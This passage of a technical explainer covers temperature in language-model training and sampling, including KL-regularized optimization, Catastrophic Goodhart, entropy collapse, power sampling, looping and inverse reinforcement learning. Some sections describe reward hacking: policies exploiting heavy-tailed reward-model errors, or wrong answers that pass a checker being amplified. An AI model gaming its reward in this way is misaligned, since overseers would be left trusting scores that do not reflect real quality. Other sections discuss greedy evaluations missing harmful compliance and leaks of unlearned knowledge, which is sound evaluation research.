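while other answers keep their own rewards. Putting this into the formula cancels π₀(y), so all good answers become equally likely. With a threshold of 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the anchor is B, A's reward rises to 1.29, and the optimal policy gives each of them half the time.

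In the two-number task, many MARA runs learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often while keeping the correct format. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended prompts and scored it with a second reward model not used in training. RLOO, in the table, is another algorithm that compares several sampled answers.

| Training | Score from second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
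|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Standard errors are about 0.1 for the scores and 0.25 for the number of distinct kinds, so the reverse version's gain in variety is within the noise. Semantic diversity, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning, decreased with every method. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm, but their overall structures were no more varied.

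The effect may be modest partly because the method equalizes the probabilities of individual strings. A good idea with a hundred acceptable phrasings gets a hundred times the probability of one with a single phrasing, just as extra paths to the meadow favoured Stag in the coordination game. The method also removes the reference policy's influence among answers above the threshold. If a reward model mistakenly gives a high score to a strange string, MARA makes that string as likely as a sensible answer, whereas the ordinary penalty would have kept it rare.

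### Errors in the reward model

The KL penalty in training from human feedback is mainly meant to limit the damage from such mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether it can do so depends on how common extreme errors are. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of an answer and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, and light-tailed otherwise.

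Suppose that under the reference policy, measured reward has a heavy tail, with a 1/t³ chance of exceeding t. The chance of a reward above a million is then 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this chance to one in ten thousand, and otherwise behaves like the reference, gains about 150 in average reward, with a KL divergence from the reference of only about 0.003. Raising the chance of a reward above a billion to one in a million gains about 1,500, with a KL divergence of 0.00005.

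The KL divergence stays small because it depends on how often the policy now gives the extreme answers, multiplied by the logarithm of how much rarer they used to be. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than the rewards do. With an exponential tail, a given gain in average reward needs roughly the same KL divergence however extreme the answers are, and with a normal distribution it needs more as the answers become more extreme.

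In the heavy-tailed case, 99.99 per cent of the first policy's answers are the same as before, so if the extreme rewards are errors, average quality hardly changes while measured reward rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Z is also infinite at every positive temperature, so the formula for π* does not apply and the regularized objective has no maximum.

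Light-tailed errors can be harmless if they are independent of quality. Suppose the measured reward is U = V + X, where quality V and error X are independent and normally distributed under the reference, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying the reference density by exp(U/τ) and normalizing moves the mean of each to 1/τ. Half of the improvement in measured reward is then an improvement in quality, which rises as the temperature τ falls. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality grows without bound for independent light-tailed errors in general, provided that quality has no upper limit.

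Whether the error is independent of quality, V, matters a great deal, though. In one of their examples, the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward is unbiased. But a very high reward is much more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large error than from an excellent answer with no error. At very low temperatures, the optimal policy therefore gives answers with V no higher than 1.

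Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat with the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that Starling scores unusually highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama gives it a log-probability of about −1,340. Using it 1 per cent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.

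A search like this cannot rule out higher scores elsewhere, and the light tails do not show that the errors are independent of true quality. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that true quality can fall when optimization goes too far. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to dependence between error and quality, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training from human feedback has worked. They also note that training may not find the low-KL policies in their proofs, and that a bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure.

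Much recent training for mathematics and programming uses bounded rewards, usually 1 for an answer that passes a check and 0 otherwise. Bounded rewards remove heavy tails, but the checker can still make mistakes. If the reference gives correct answers 10 per cent of the time and wrong answers that pass the check 1 per cent of the time, the zero-temperature limit gives these wrong answers 9 per cent of the time.

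### What training reaches in practice

Training of this kind often drops the KL penalty. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and a KL coefficient of zero. Entropy fell steadily towards zero. After 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, it had fallen by 73 per cent, and the models had made 76 per cent of their eventual gain in performance. Performance R and entropy H fitted the curve R = −a exp(H) + b well, which implies that performance reaches a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero.

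The formula's zero-temperature limit does not require such a large loss. With rewards of 0 and 1, the limit is the reference policy restricted to correct answers, and its KL divergence from the reference is log(1/p), where p is the reference's chance of being correct. If p is 0.1, the divergence is 2.3 for the whole answer. A policy that always writes one particular correct 1,000-token solution has a divergence of 105, even if the reference gives each of those tokens a probability of 90 per cent. With no penalty in the objective, both policies earn the same expected reward, and the update rule and the samples determine which kind the model approaches.

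Results on repeated attempts also suggest that training does not reach the optimum given by the formula. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards often raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt but lowers the chance of solving it at least once in several. The exact optimum would multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/τ) on every training prompt, so the chance of success would rise for any number of attempts. The formula can't be used to predict results on new prompts, because it leaves out how changes to the shared network affect them.

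*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models that lose more entropy tend to be worse calibrated, meaning that their stated or implied confidence matches their accuracy less closely.

Even with a penalty, a finite number of samples can keep a model from reaching the optimum. Answer A, with a reference probability of 0.01, is missing from about 85 per cent of groups of 16 samples. If its probability were one in a million, most runs of 10,000 such groups would not include it, however low the temperature. Clipping further slows the growth of an answer's probability. PPO and similar algorithms stop rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond a set fraction, often 20 per cent, in one round of updates. At that rate, a token's probability takes more than twenty rounds to rise from 1 to 50 per cent.

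A KL penalty summed over tokens can also be weakest where variety matters most. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without an answer key, in which the model earns a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The final answer may be only a few tokens long, so making it always the same adds little to the penalty. The paper proposes excluding those tokens from both the reward signal and the penalty. The model can then make its answers agree only by changing its reasoning, and the KL penalty for making that reasoning uniform grows at least in proportion to its length.

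Cui and colleagues instead apply a KL penalty only to the tokens whose updates contribute most to the loss of entropy. According to *Recipe*, a guide for the training library verl, their two methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter one. The temperature in such a program is not the τ in the formula, because most tokens have no penalty.

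Some algorithms also replace the reference during training, as in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2026). With fixed rewards, each replacement acts like a further cut in temperature. In the example, solving the problem exactly ten times at τ = 0.1, and replacing the reference with each solution, would change the favoured answer from B to A even though τ stays fixed.

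## Sampling from a language model at high and low temperature

A trained language model assigns a probability to every possible text. Whoever runs the model chooses how to sample from that distribution, usually by adjusting a setting also called temperature. The model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the program samples one from the softmax of the scores. At temperature 1, texts appear with the probabilities the model learned. Temperature 0 conventionally means greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

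Greedy decoding is easy to confuse with two other limits. One is the most probable whole text, which may begin with a token that greedy decoding would not choose. The other is the zero-temperature limit of training with a KL penalty, where only the texts with the highest reward remain.

### Tokens, whole texts and rewards

Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each text that starts with A has probability 0.06. After B there is only one continuation, so that text has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks A and then one of its ten continuations, but the most probable text starts with B. In the training limit, the model always starts with A if only the A texts are correct, and it keeps the original 60 to 40 split if all eleven texts have the same reward.

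Sampling each token at temperature τ raises every next-token probability to the power α = 1/τ and rescales, which changes the odds of A over B from 1.5 to 1.5^α. One can instead raise the probability of each whole text to the power α and rescale. The ten A texts, each with probability 0.06, then have a total weight of 10 × 0.06^α, and the one B text, with probability 0.4, has a weight of 0.4^α. B is more likely than A once α exceeds log 10 / log(0.4/0.06), or about 1.21.

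| Exponent α | Token temperature τ | A, sharpening each token | A, sharpening whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.21 | 0.82 | 62% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 18% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 84% | 0.5% |
| limit | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that low-temperature sampling and whole-text sharpening differ in general, and call it a common misconception that they are the same. They differ because whole-text sharpening multiplies a token's weight by an extra factor, the sum of its continuations' probabilities, each raised to the power α. With α = 2, this factor is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for A and 1 for B, so odds of 2.25 to 1 in favour of A become 0.225 to 1. Whole-text sharpening therefore disfavours tokens that leave many continuations open. An entropy bonus has the opposite effect, which is why the agent preferred the room with eight doors.

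*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) shows that whole-text sharpening is also a case of KL-regularized training in which the reward is the model's own log-probability for the text. At a training temperature of τ, the optimal policy is proportional to π₀(y)^(1 + 1/τ), and its zero-temperature limit is the most probable text. The training and token temperatures still have different scales, so an exponent of 4 corresponds to a training temperature of 1/3 but a token temperature of 1/4.

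### The most probable text is often a bad one

Nobody can list every text a model might write, but a program can still find a model's most probable translation of a sentence. Adding a token never raises a text's probability, so the program can abandon a partial translation once it is less probable than the most probable complete translation found so far. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used this method to find the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. They compared it with greedy decoding and with beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial translations at each step. A higher BLEU score means that a translation more closely matches a human one.

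| Method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Ordinary search methods worked well because they failed to find it. With a larger and better model, the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8 per cent of sentences.

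A short text can be the most probable output because the probability of a long one is the product of many token probabilities. If every token of a good 40-token translation has probability 0.9, the whole translation has probability 0.015. An empty translation with probability 0.02 is then the most probable output, although 98 per cent of samples would contain some text. Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens.

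Length is only part of the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne divided each log-probability by the length of the translation, exact search produced translations of about the right length. But on the subset of sentences they tested, exact search scored 36.4, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) gives an example in which the empty translation ranked first and the best translation ranked tenth.

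### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Those were small translation models, and exact search is impossible for the long answers of current models. Sampling from a sharpened distribution over whole texts can still get part of the way to the most probable text. Karan and Du do this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version, with a probability that depends on how likely each is under the sharpened distribution and how likely the program was to propose it. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. With unlimited attempts, it would sample exactly from the sharpened distribution.

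They used an exponent of 4 on three open models. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions. The last column shows scores for the same models after GRPO training on mathematics problems. All scores are the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

| Model and task | Ordinary sampling | Low token temperature | Whole-text sharpening | GRPO |
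|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
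| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Whole-text sharpening beat a low token temperature in all nine cases without any training, though it generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. In most cases, a low token temperature alone produced more than half of the gain. Whole-text sharpening had its largest advantage over GRPO on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, partly because GRPO had made that model worse than it was before training.

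The scores may not show that the sharpened distribution is a good target, because Talwar and colleagues argue that the samplers never reach it. They found that Karan and Du's method at high exponents mostly accepts whichever version is more probable, as a hill-climbing search does. They also examined the method of *Power-SMC* (2026), which extends many partial texts in parallel and copies the promising ones. It runs 7 to 40 times faster than Karan and Du's method and scored at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons. When Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 parallel texts, the final texts descended from only six distinct beginnings, and the samples were about equally probable whether the exponent was 1.5 or 4.

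A much cruder method did nearly as well as Power-SMC on mathematics. It samples 16 texts at a temperature of 0.25 and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. On MATH500, it scored 70.0 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6 for Power-SMC. With the instruction-tuned version of the model, both methods scored 76.9. On GPQA, the cruder method scored 1.5 to 3 points lower.

Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the sharpened distribution directly. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed to very short answers, much as the translation models had assigned higher probability to empty ones. The instruction-tuned version kept a reasonable length. Compared with sampling at a low token temperature, its score rose from 75.4 to 78.4 on MATH500 and from 35.1 to 41.0, or about twelve questions, on GPQA. Phi-3.5-mini gained two points on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA. The samplers thus seem to have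 avoided very short answers because they did not fully reach the sharpened distribution. Karan and Du's samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B are consistent with this explanation, averaging 679 tokens compared with 600 for ordinary sampling.

Sharpening can also hurt when a program takes several samples and picks the most common answer. Suppose four correct texts have a probability of 10 per cent each and lead to the same answer. One wrong text has 15 per cent, and 45 others have 1 per cent each and all give different wrong answers. The correct answer leads by 40 per cent to 15. Raising each text's probability to the fourth power and renormalizing gives the correct answer 44 per cent and the leading wrong answer 56. A single sample is more likely to be right than before, but a majority vote over many samples will usually be wrong.

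Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, observed this pattern in real models. Replacing ordinary sampling with whole-text sharpening lowered voting accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. They also point out that the same exponent has very different effects on different problems. For exponents α slightly above 1, the KL divergence from the original distribution is about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of the texts' log-probabilities, which differs widely between problems. They report reversing the losses by reweighting texts by their rank within each problem and limiting the advantage of the top few.

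### Loops at low temperature

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and at low temperatures they often start repeating themselves. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or word pieces at least 20 times.

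With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76 per cent of its answers, and a 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37 per cent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4 per cent. Most models looped more on harder problems, and looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures.

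Since the student models loop far more than their teachers, Pipis and colleagues blame errors in learning. One of their explanations is that some steps are hard to learn. Suppose that at some point the teacher takes the right step 70 per cent of the time and goes back to an earlier step 30 per cent of the time. A student that cannot tell the right step from four wrong ones gives each of the five a probability of 14 per cent, but it learns the easy step back correctly. Going back is then the most probable single action, so a greedy student goes back every time. At temperature τ, we can calculate the average number of visits to this point before the student takes any of the five steps forward by raising the probabilities to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to sum to 1.

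| Temperature τ | Goes back | Average visits before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 409 |
| 0 | 100% | never moves on |

Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial maze with this structure. With greedy decoding, the model reached the goal 5 per cent of the time, whereas picking one of the five paths at random would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

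Their other explanation requires only a near-tie. They trained a model on walks in which all five paths were equally likely, and it learned probabilities close to one fifth each. But its small errors tended to favour the same paths on every return, and at zero temperature these errors decided every choice, so greedy decoding kept retrying paths that had already failed. It reached the goal 44 per cent of the time, compared with about 99 per cent at the positive temperatures they tested, where the errors were too small to matter.

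A higher temperature does not correct errors in what the model has learned. In a version of the first maze whose training walks also explored wrong paths, the model at a temperature of 1 took 2.7 times as many steps as a perfect learner would. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. They acknowledge that the mazes are much simpler than mathematics and that loops in real models probably have other causes too. One is that each time a model repeats a passage, the probability that it will repeat it again rises.

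Developers of reasoning models commonly advise against very low temperatures. They usually suggest temperatures from 0.6 to 1, to avoid loops and encourage different lines of reasoning, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

Even at temperature zero, a language model may not produce the same text every time. Computers round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the terms. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A server may add terms in a different order depending on how many requests it processes together, and this changes the token scores slightly. If the top two tokens nearly tie, the change can determine which one the model picks, and all the text after it may then differ.

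### Testing a sampled model with greedy decoding

Many evaluations use greedy decoding because it needs only one answer to each question, but the result can be misleading if users receive samples. Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 60 per cent of the time and complies otherwise. A greedy test records a refusal, but 40 per cent of users get what they asked for. A greedy test can also overstate a problem. It would find loops in three quarters of the small Qwen model's answers to AIME problems, but few users would see loops at the recommended temperatures.

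In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) studied unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. The models they tested included a version of Llama 2 that Microsoft researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its greedy answers to questions about the books suggested that it had forgotten them, but some of its sampled answers were correct.

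Scholten and colleagues use the number of samples that leak the information to calculate an upper bound on the probability that the next sample will leak it. The bound was above 10 per cent for 38 per cent of the questions. An upper bound is not an estimate, since with only a few samples it would be high even for a model that never leaks. It becomes informative with many samples. For example, 1,024 samples without a leak would put the probability below 0.3 per cent, at a confidence level of 95 per cent.

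They also took 1,024 samples per request from three open models on 100 harmful requests. For each model, sampled answers were more toxic on average than greedy ones. The models were small and are now old, so the size of the gap may differ in current ones. In any model, though, a single greedy answer leaves out the rest of the distribution.

Lowering a model's temperature reduces leaks of information it should forget, but also makes its other answers less varied. Scholten and colleagues instead trained the model to be less random on the topics it should forget, and set the temperature to zero only when its average confidence in an answer passed a threshold. This reduced leaks in their tests while preserving variety elsewhere. The temperature rule protects only a model that the developer runs, because anyone who has the weights can sample at any temperature.

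### Rare behaviour in many samples

If a behaviour has probability p in each independent sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, this chance is 0.1 per cent in a thousand samples and 99.995 per cent in ten million, with about ten occurrences expected in the larger set. A test of ordinary size will therefore almost certainly miss such a behaviour, even though it is very likely to appear once the model is in wide use.

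The probability of a behaviour also varies between prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures it separately for each prompt, by sampling many times or by computing the model's probability of a particular output. A prompt can therefore provide information about the risk even if it has never produced the behaviour. If the model answers each of n prompts once, the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is its probability on prompt i. The few prompts with the highest probabilities often account for most of this chance.

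They extrapolate from those few prompts, using their finding that −log p for the riskiest prompt falls roughly as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in ten thousand. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases in the number of prompts bring it to 4.1, so the riskiest prompt in 100,000 should produce the behaviour about 1.7 per cent of the time.

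To test the method, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking how to make the substance. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt in a set of up to 90,000 would be, for two Claude models and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The other forecasts could be far off, as the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts.

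Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which is only a proxy for useful instructions. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in actual use. It would not account for an attacker who learns from failed attempts and writes better prompts.

The effect of temperature on rare behaviour depends on whether the behaviour comes from an unlikely token or an unusual prompt. Suppose that every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad reply, which depends on a single unlikely token, and that one other token has nearly all the remaining probability. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, so the chance falls to about one in a trillion, and ten million samples would probably contain no bad reply. Suppose instead that the bad token is the most probable one for one prompt in a million. Greedy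 decoding then gives a bad reply to every such prompt, so ten million prompts would still produce about ten bad replies.

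## Inferring preferences from noisy choices, and the off-switch game

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's rewards from its choices, given a model of how the agent chooses. Some machine-learning researchers hope to use it to teach machines what people want, since few people could write their own preferences down as a reward function. Most IRL methods assume that the observed agent is either an exact maximizer or some kind of softmax agent (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). A softmax agent's behaviour reveals much more about its rewards than an exact maximizer's does.

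Suppose actions A, B and C are worth 1, 0.9 and 0. An exact maximizer always picks A, so an observer learns only that A is best. The agent would behave the same way if B were worth 0 and C 0.9. For a softmax agent, the log odds of choosing one action over another equal the difference in their rewards divided by τ, so an observer who knows τ can recover all the differences. Even without knowing τ, the observer can work out that the gap between A and C is ten times the gap between A and B.

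This works at every positive temperature if the observer has unlimited data. At low temperatures the data become expensive.

| Temperature τ | A | B | C | Choices per appearance of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0% | 39.8% | 16.2% | 6 |
| 0.2 | 62.0% | 37.6% | 0.42% | 240 |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.0000002% | 550 million |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | about 3 × 10⁴³ |

At τ = 0.05, C appears about twice in a billion choices. Very high temperatures also make preferences hard to infer, because the agent then chooses all the actions about equally often. If the agent chooses only between A and C, the observer needs about 900 choices at τ = 0.42 to estimate the gap with a standard error of 5 per cent, compared with about 88,000 at τ = 0.1 and 160,000 at τ = 10.

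Better questions can recover the information lost when choices have no noise. An exact maximizer offered either B for certain or a lottery that gives A with probability q and C otherwise prefers the lottery when q is above 0.9, so ten well-chosen questions are enough to find B's value to within a thousandth of the distance from C to A. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) extend this classical result about lotteries to decisions over time. They also study comparisons, in which a person sees two examples of behaviour and picks the better one. Softmax comparisons contain more information than error-free ones because they show how much better one example is, not only which is better. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

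### What stays hidden over several steps

When actions have later consequences, even a softmax agent's complete policy leaves part of the reward undetermined. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has to pay 9 to enter a room, gets 1 for each step it stays, and gets 10 when it leaves. The payment works like a deposit that earns interest at the agent's discount rate, so it does not affect the agent's decisions, and an observer who sees only those decisions cannot tell whether the deposit exists.

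Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that such deposits are the only thing left undetermined when the reward depends on the state and the action. Take any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and assign any number v(s) to each state s. Exactly one reward function then makes π the optimal policy with an entropy bonus and makes v(s) the soft value of each state:

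r(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T gives the probabilities of the next state s′. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The n missing numbers are the values of the states.

Observing a second agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor can help determine those rewards. Suppose entering a room gives a reward of −9 and leaving it one step later gives 10. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 values the later 10 at only 5 when it enters, so it avoids the room. Cao and colleagues prove that policies observed under two discount factors, or in two environments, determine the reward up to a constant if the two problems differ enough in how actions affect the future. If they differ only slightly,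 small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. A known deadline can also be enough, because the agent's policy changes as the deadline approaches.

Exact maximizers reveal far less about their rewards in a single environment. Cao and colleagues point out that any behaviour is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, and also under a reward that is positive for the observed action in each state and zero for the others. Observing exact maximizers in several well-chosen environments helps here too. Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin and Singh showing that this can determine rewards that depend only on the state, up to scale and an added constant.

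Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state as well, so behaviour also fails to reveal how the reward is split among an action's possible outcomes. If an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability, an agent behaves the same way whether heads pays 3 and tails −1, or the reverse, since both average 1. But in an environment where heads comes up 90 per cent of the time, the two versions average 2.6 and −0.6. They prove that if the dynamics change in enough states, a reward learned in the old environment can be almost arbitrary in the new one.

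The results cover two kinds of softmax agent. One has an entropy bonus at every step and takes its own future randomness into account. The other, called Boltzmann-rational, applies softmax to the values that actions would have if all later choices were optimal. An observer cannot determine deposits, or how an average is divided among possible next states, from either agent's policy. Neither affects how the reward ranks policies in the original environment, so an observer of a softmax agent can recover the full ranking. An observer of an exact maximizer learns only which actions are best in each state. That is enough to compute an optimal policy for the same environment, but not to choose the better of two imperfect policies.

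With limited data, the observer must also choose one of the many rewards that fit. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* uses a least-squares rule for this choice and bounds the resulting error for a finite number of observed steps.

### Assuming the wrong choice model

The laboratory evidence suggests that a person's temperature is hard to know and may change from one task to another. The first problem matters little for reward inference. An observer who assumes twice the true temperature infers rewards twice as large, and doubling every reward does not change which policies are better. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a wrong temperature preserves the ranking of policies for both kinds of softmax agent. For the Boltzmann-rational model, it is the only mistake about the agent that always preserves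 this ranking.

The guarantee requires the agent to have the same temperature in every state. Suppose a person makes one decision with a gap of 1 between two options at a temperature of 0.5, and another with a gap of 2 at a temperature of 2. She picks the better option 88 per cent of the time in the first decision and 73 per cent in the second. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 for both infers gaps of 2 and 1. A helper who relies on these estimates and can assist with only one decision would pick the less important one.

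A weaker guarantee holds for many more kinds of mistakes. If the agent has some chance of taking every action and its most likely actions are the best ones, an observer using the Boltzmann-rational model still learns which policies are optimal. Suppose an agent facing A, B and C picks A 90 per cent of the time and the other two 5 per cent each, regardless of their values. An observer who assumes softmax at τ = 0.2 infers that A is better than both by 0.58 and that B and C are equally good. The observer is right that A is best, but would choose a coin flip between A and C over B, which is a serious error when B is worth 0.9.

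An agent with an entropy bonus may fail the condition for this weaker guarantee. For example, it fails when it usually gives up reward to enter the room with eight doors. An observer who mistakes it for a Boltzmann-rational agent would conclude that this room gives more reward. Skalse and Abate also prove that assuming exact maximization is not robust to any misspecification at all.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large errors in the inferred reward can be. It uses a distance between reward functions that ignores scale and is zero when two rewards rank all policies alike. Skalse and Abate show that if the policy varies continuously with the reward, as it does under softmax, a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

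Agents that are nearly indifferent between two actions can have almost the same policy but opposite preferences. At τ = 1, an agent that values one action at 0.001 and another at 0 picks the first 50.025 per cent of the time. If the rewards were reversed, it would pick the first 49.975 per cent of the time. Because the preferences are opposite, they are as far apart as the distance measure allows, but confusing them loses the agent only 0.001 in reward. The theorem is therefore less alarming for an agent with strong preferences and a moderate temperature.

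As the temperature falls and the agent gets closer to exact maximization, the inferred value of bad actions depends more on what causes very rare mistakes. Suppose the agent with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 has a temperature of 0.05 but also picks C by a slip of the finger once in a million choices. These slips are about 550 times as common as softmax choices of C, so an observer who attributes them to softmax infers that C is worth about 0.32 instead of 0.

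Errors about the discount factor are worse than errors about the temperature. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong discount factor can change which policies look optimal. In 2024 they showed that even a nearly correct one need not give a nearly correct ranking, contrary to what they had expected. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.91 but the observer assumes 0.9. Giving up 900 units of reward now to get 1,000 at the next step then looks neutral to the observer, so the inferred reward may include such a trade. Under the true discount factor, the trade is worth 10, which could outweigh everything the agent cares about. Small errors about the environment's dynamics cause the same problem.

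These are worst cases, and a method that favours small or simple rewards would probably avoid a deposit of 900. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards could remove some of the problems, provided that the set still includes the true reward.

Experiments suggest that incorrect models of human choice do harm in ordinary cases too. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares reward inference from simulated people with various biases, in randomly generated decision processes and a driving task. Some biases made inference easier when the program modelled them correctly. Assuming softmax for everyone worsened inference by far more than it varied from one bias to another. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a nearby reward because she cannot see a distant one. A program that assumes softmax would infer that the distant reward can't be much better.

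Learning the choice model from the same data does not solve the problem in general. Skalse and Abate describe a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that a learner seeking the simplest combination of rewards and choice model always has degenerate solutions available. The softmax formula contains one such ambiguity, because reversing the signs of the temperature and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. An agent that tends to get what it wants therefore behaves exactly like one that wants the opposite and tends to fail, and only an assumption about the agent can rule out the second description.

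### Scoring how goal-directed an agent is

An observer may want to know whether an agent is pursuing a given goal at all. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which scores behaviour by how well softmax policies for that goal predict it. For a single choice among n actions, one fits the temperature that predicts the agent best and calculates

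Σ q(a) log p(a) + log n,

where q(a) is how often the agent picks a and p(a) is the softmax probability. The second term subtracts the score of a uniform guess.

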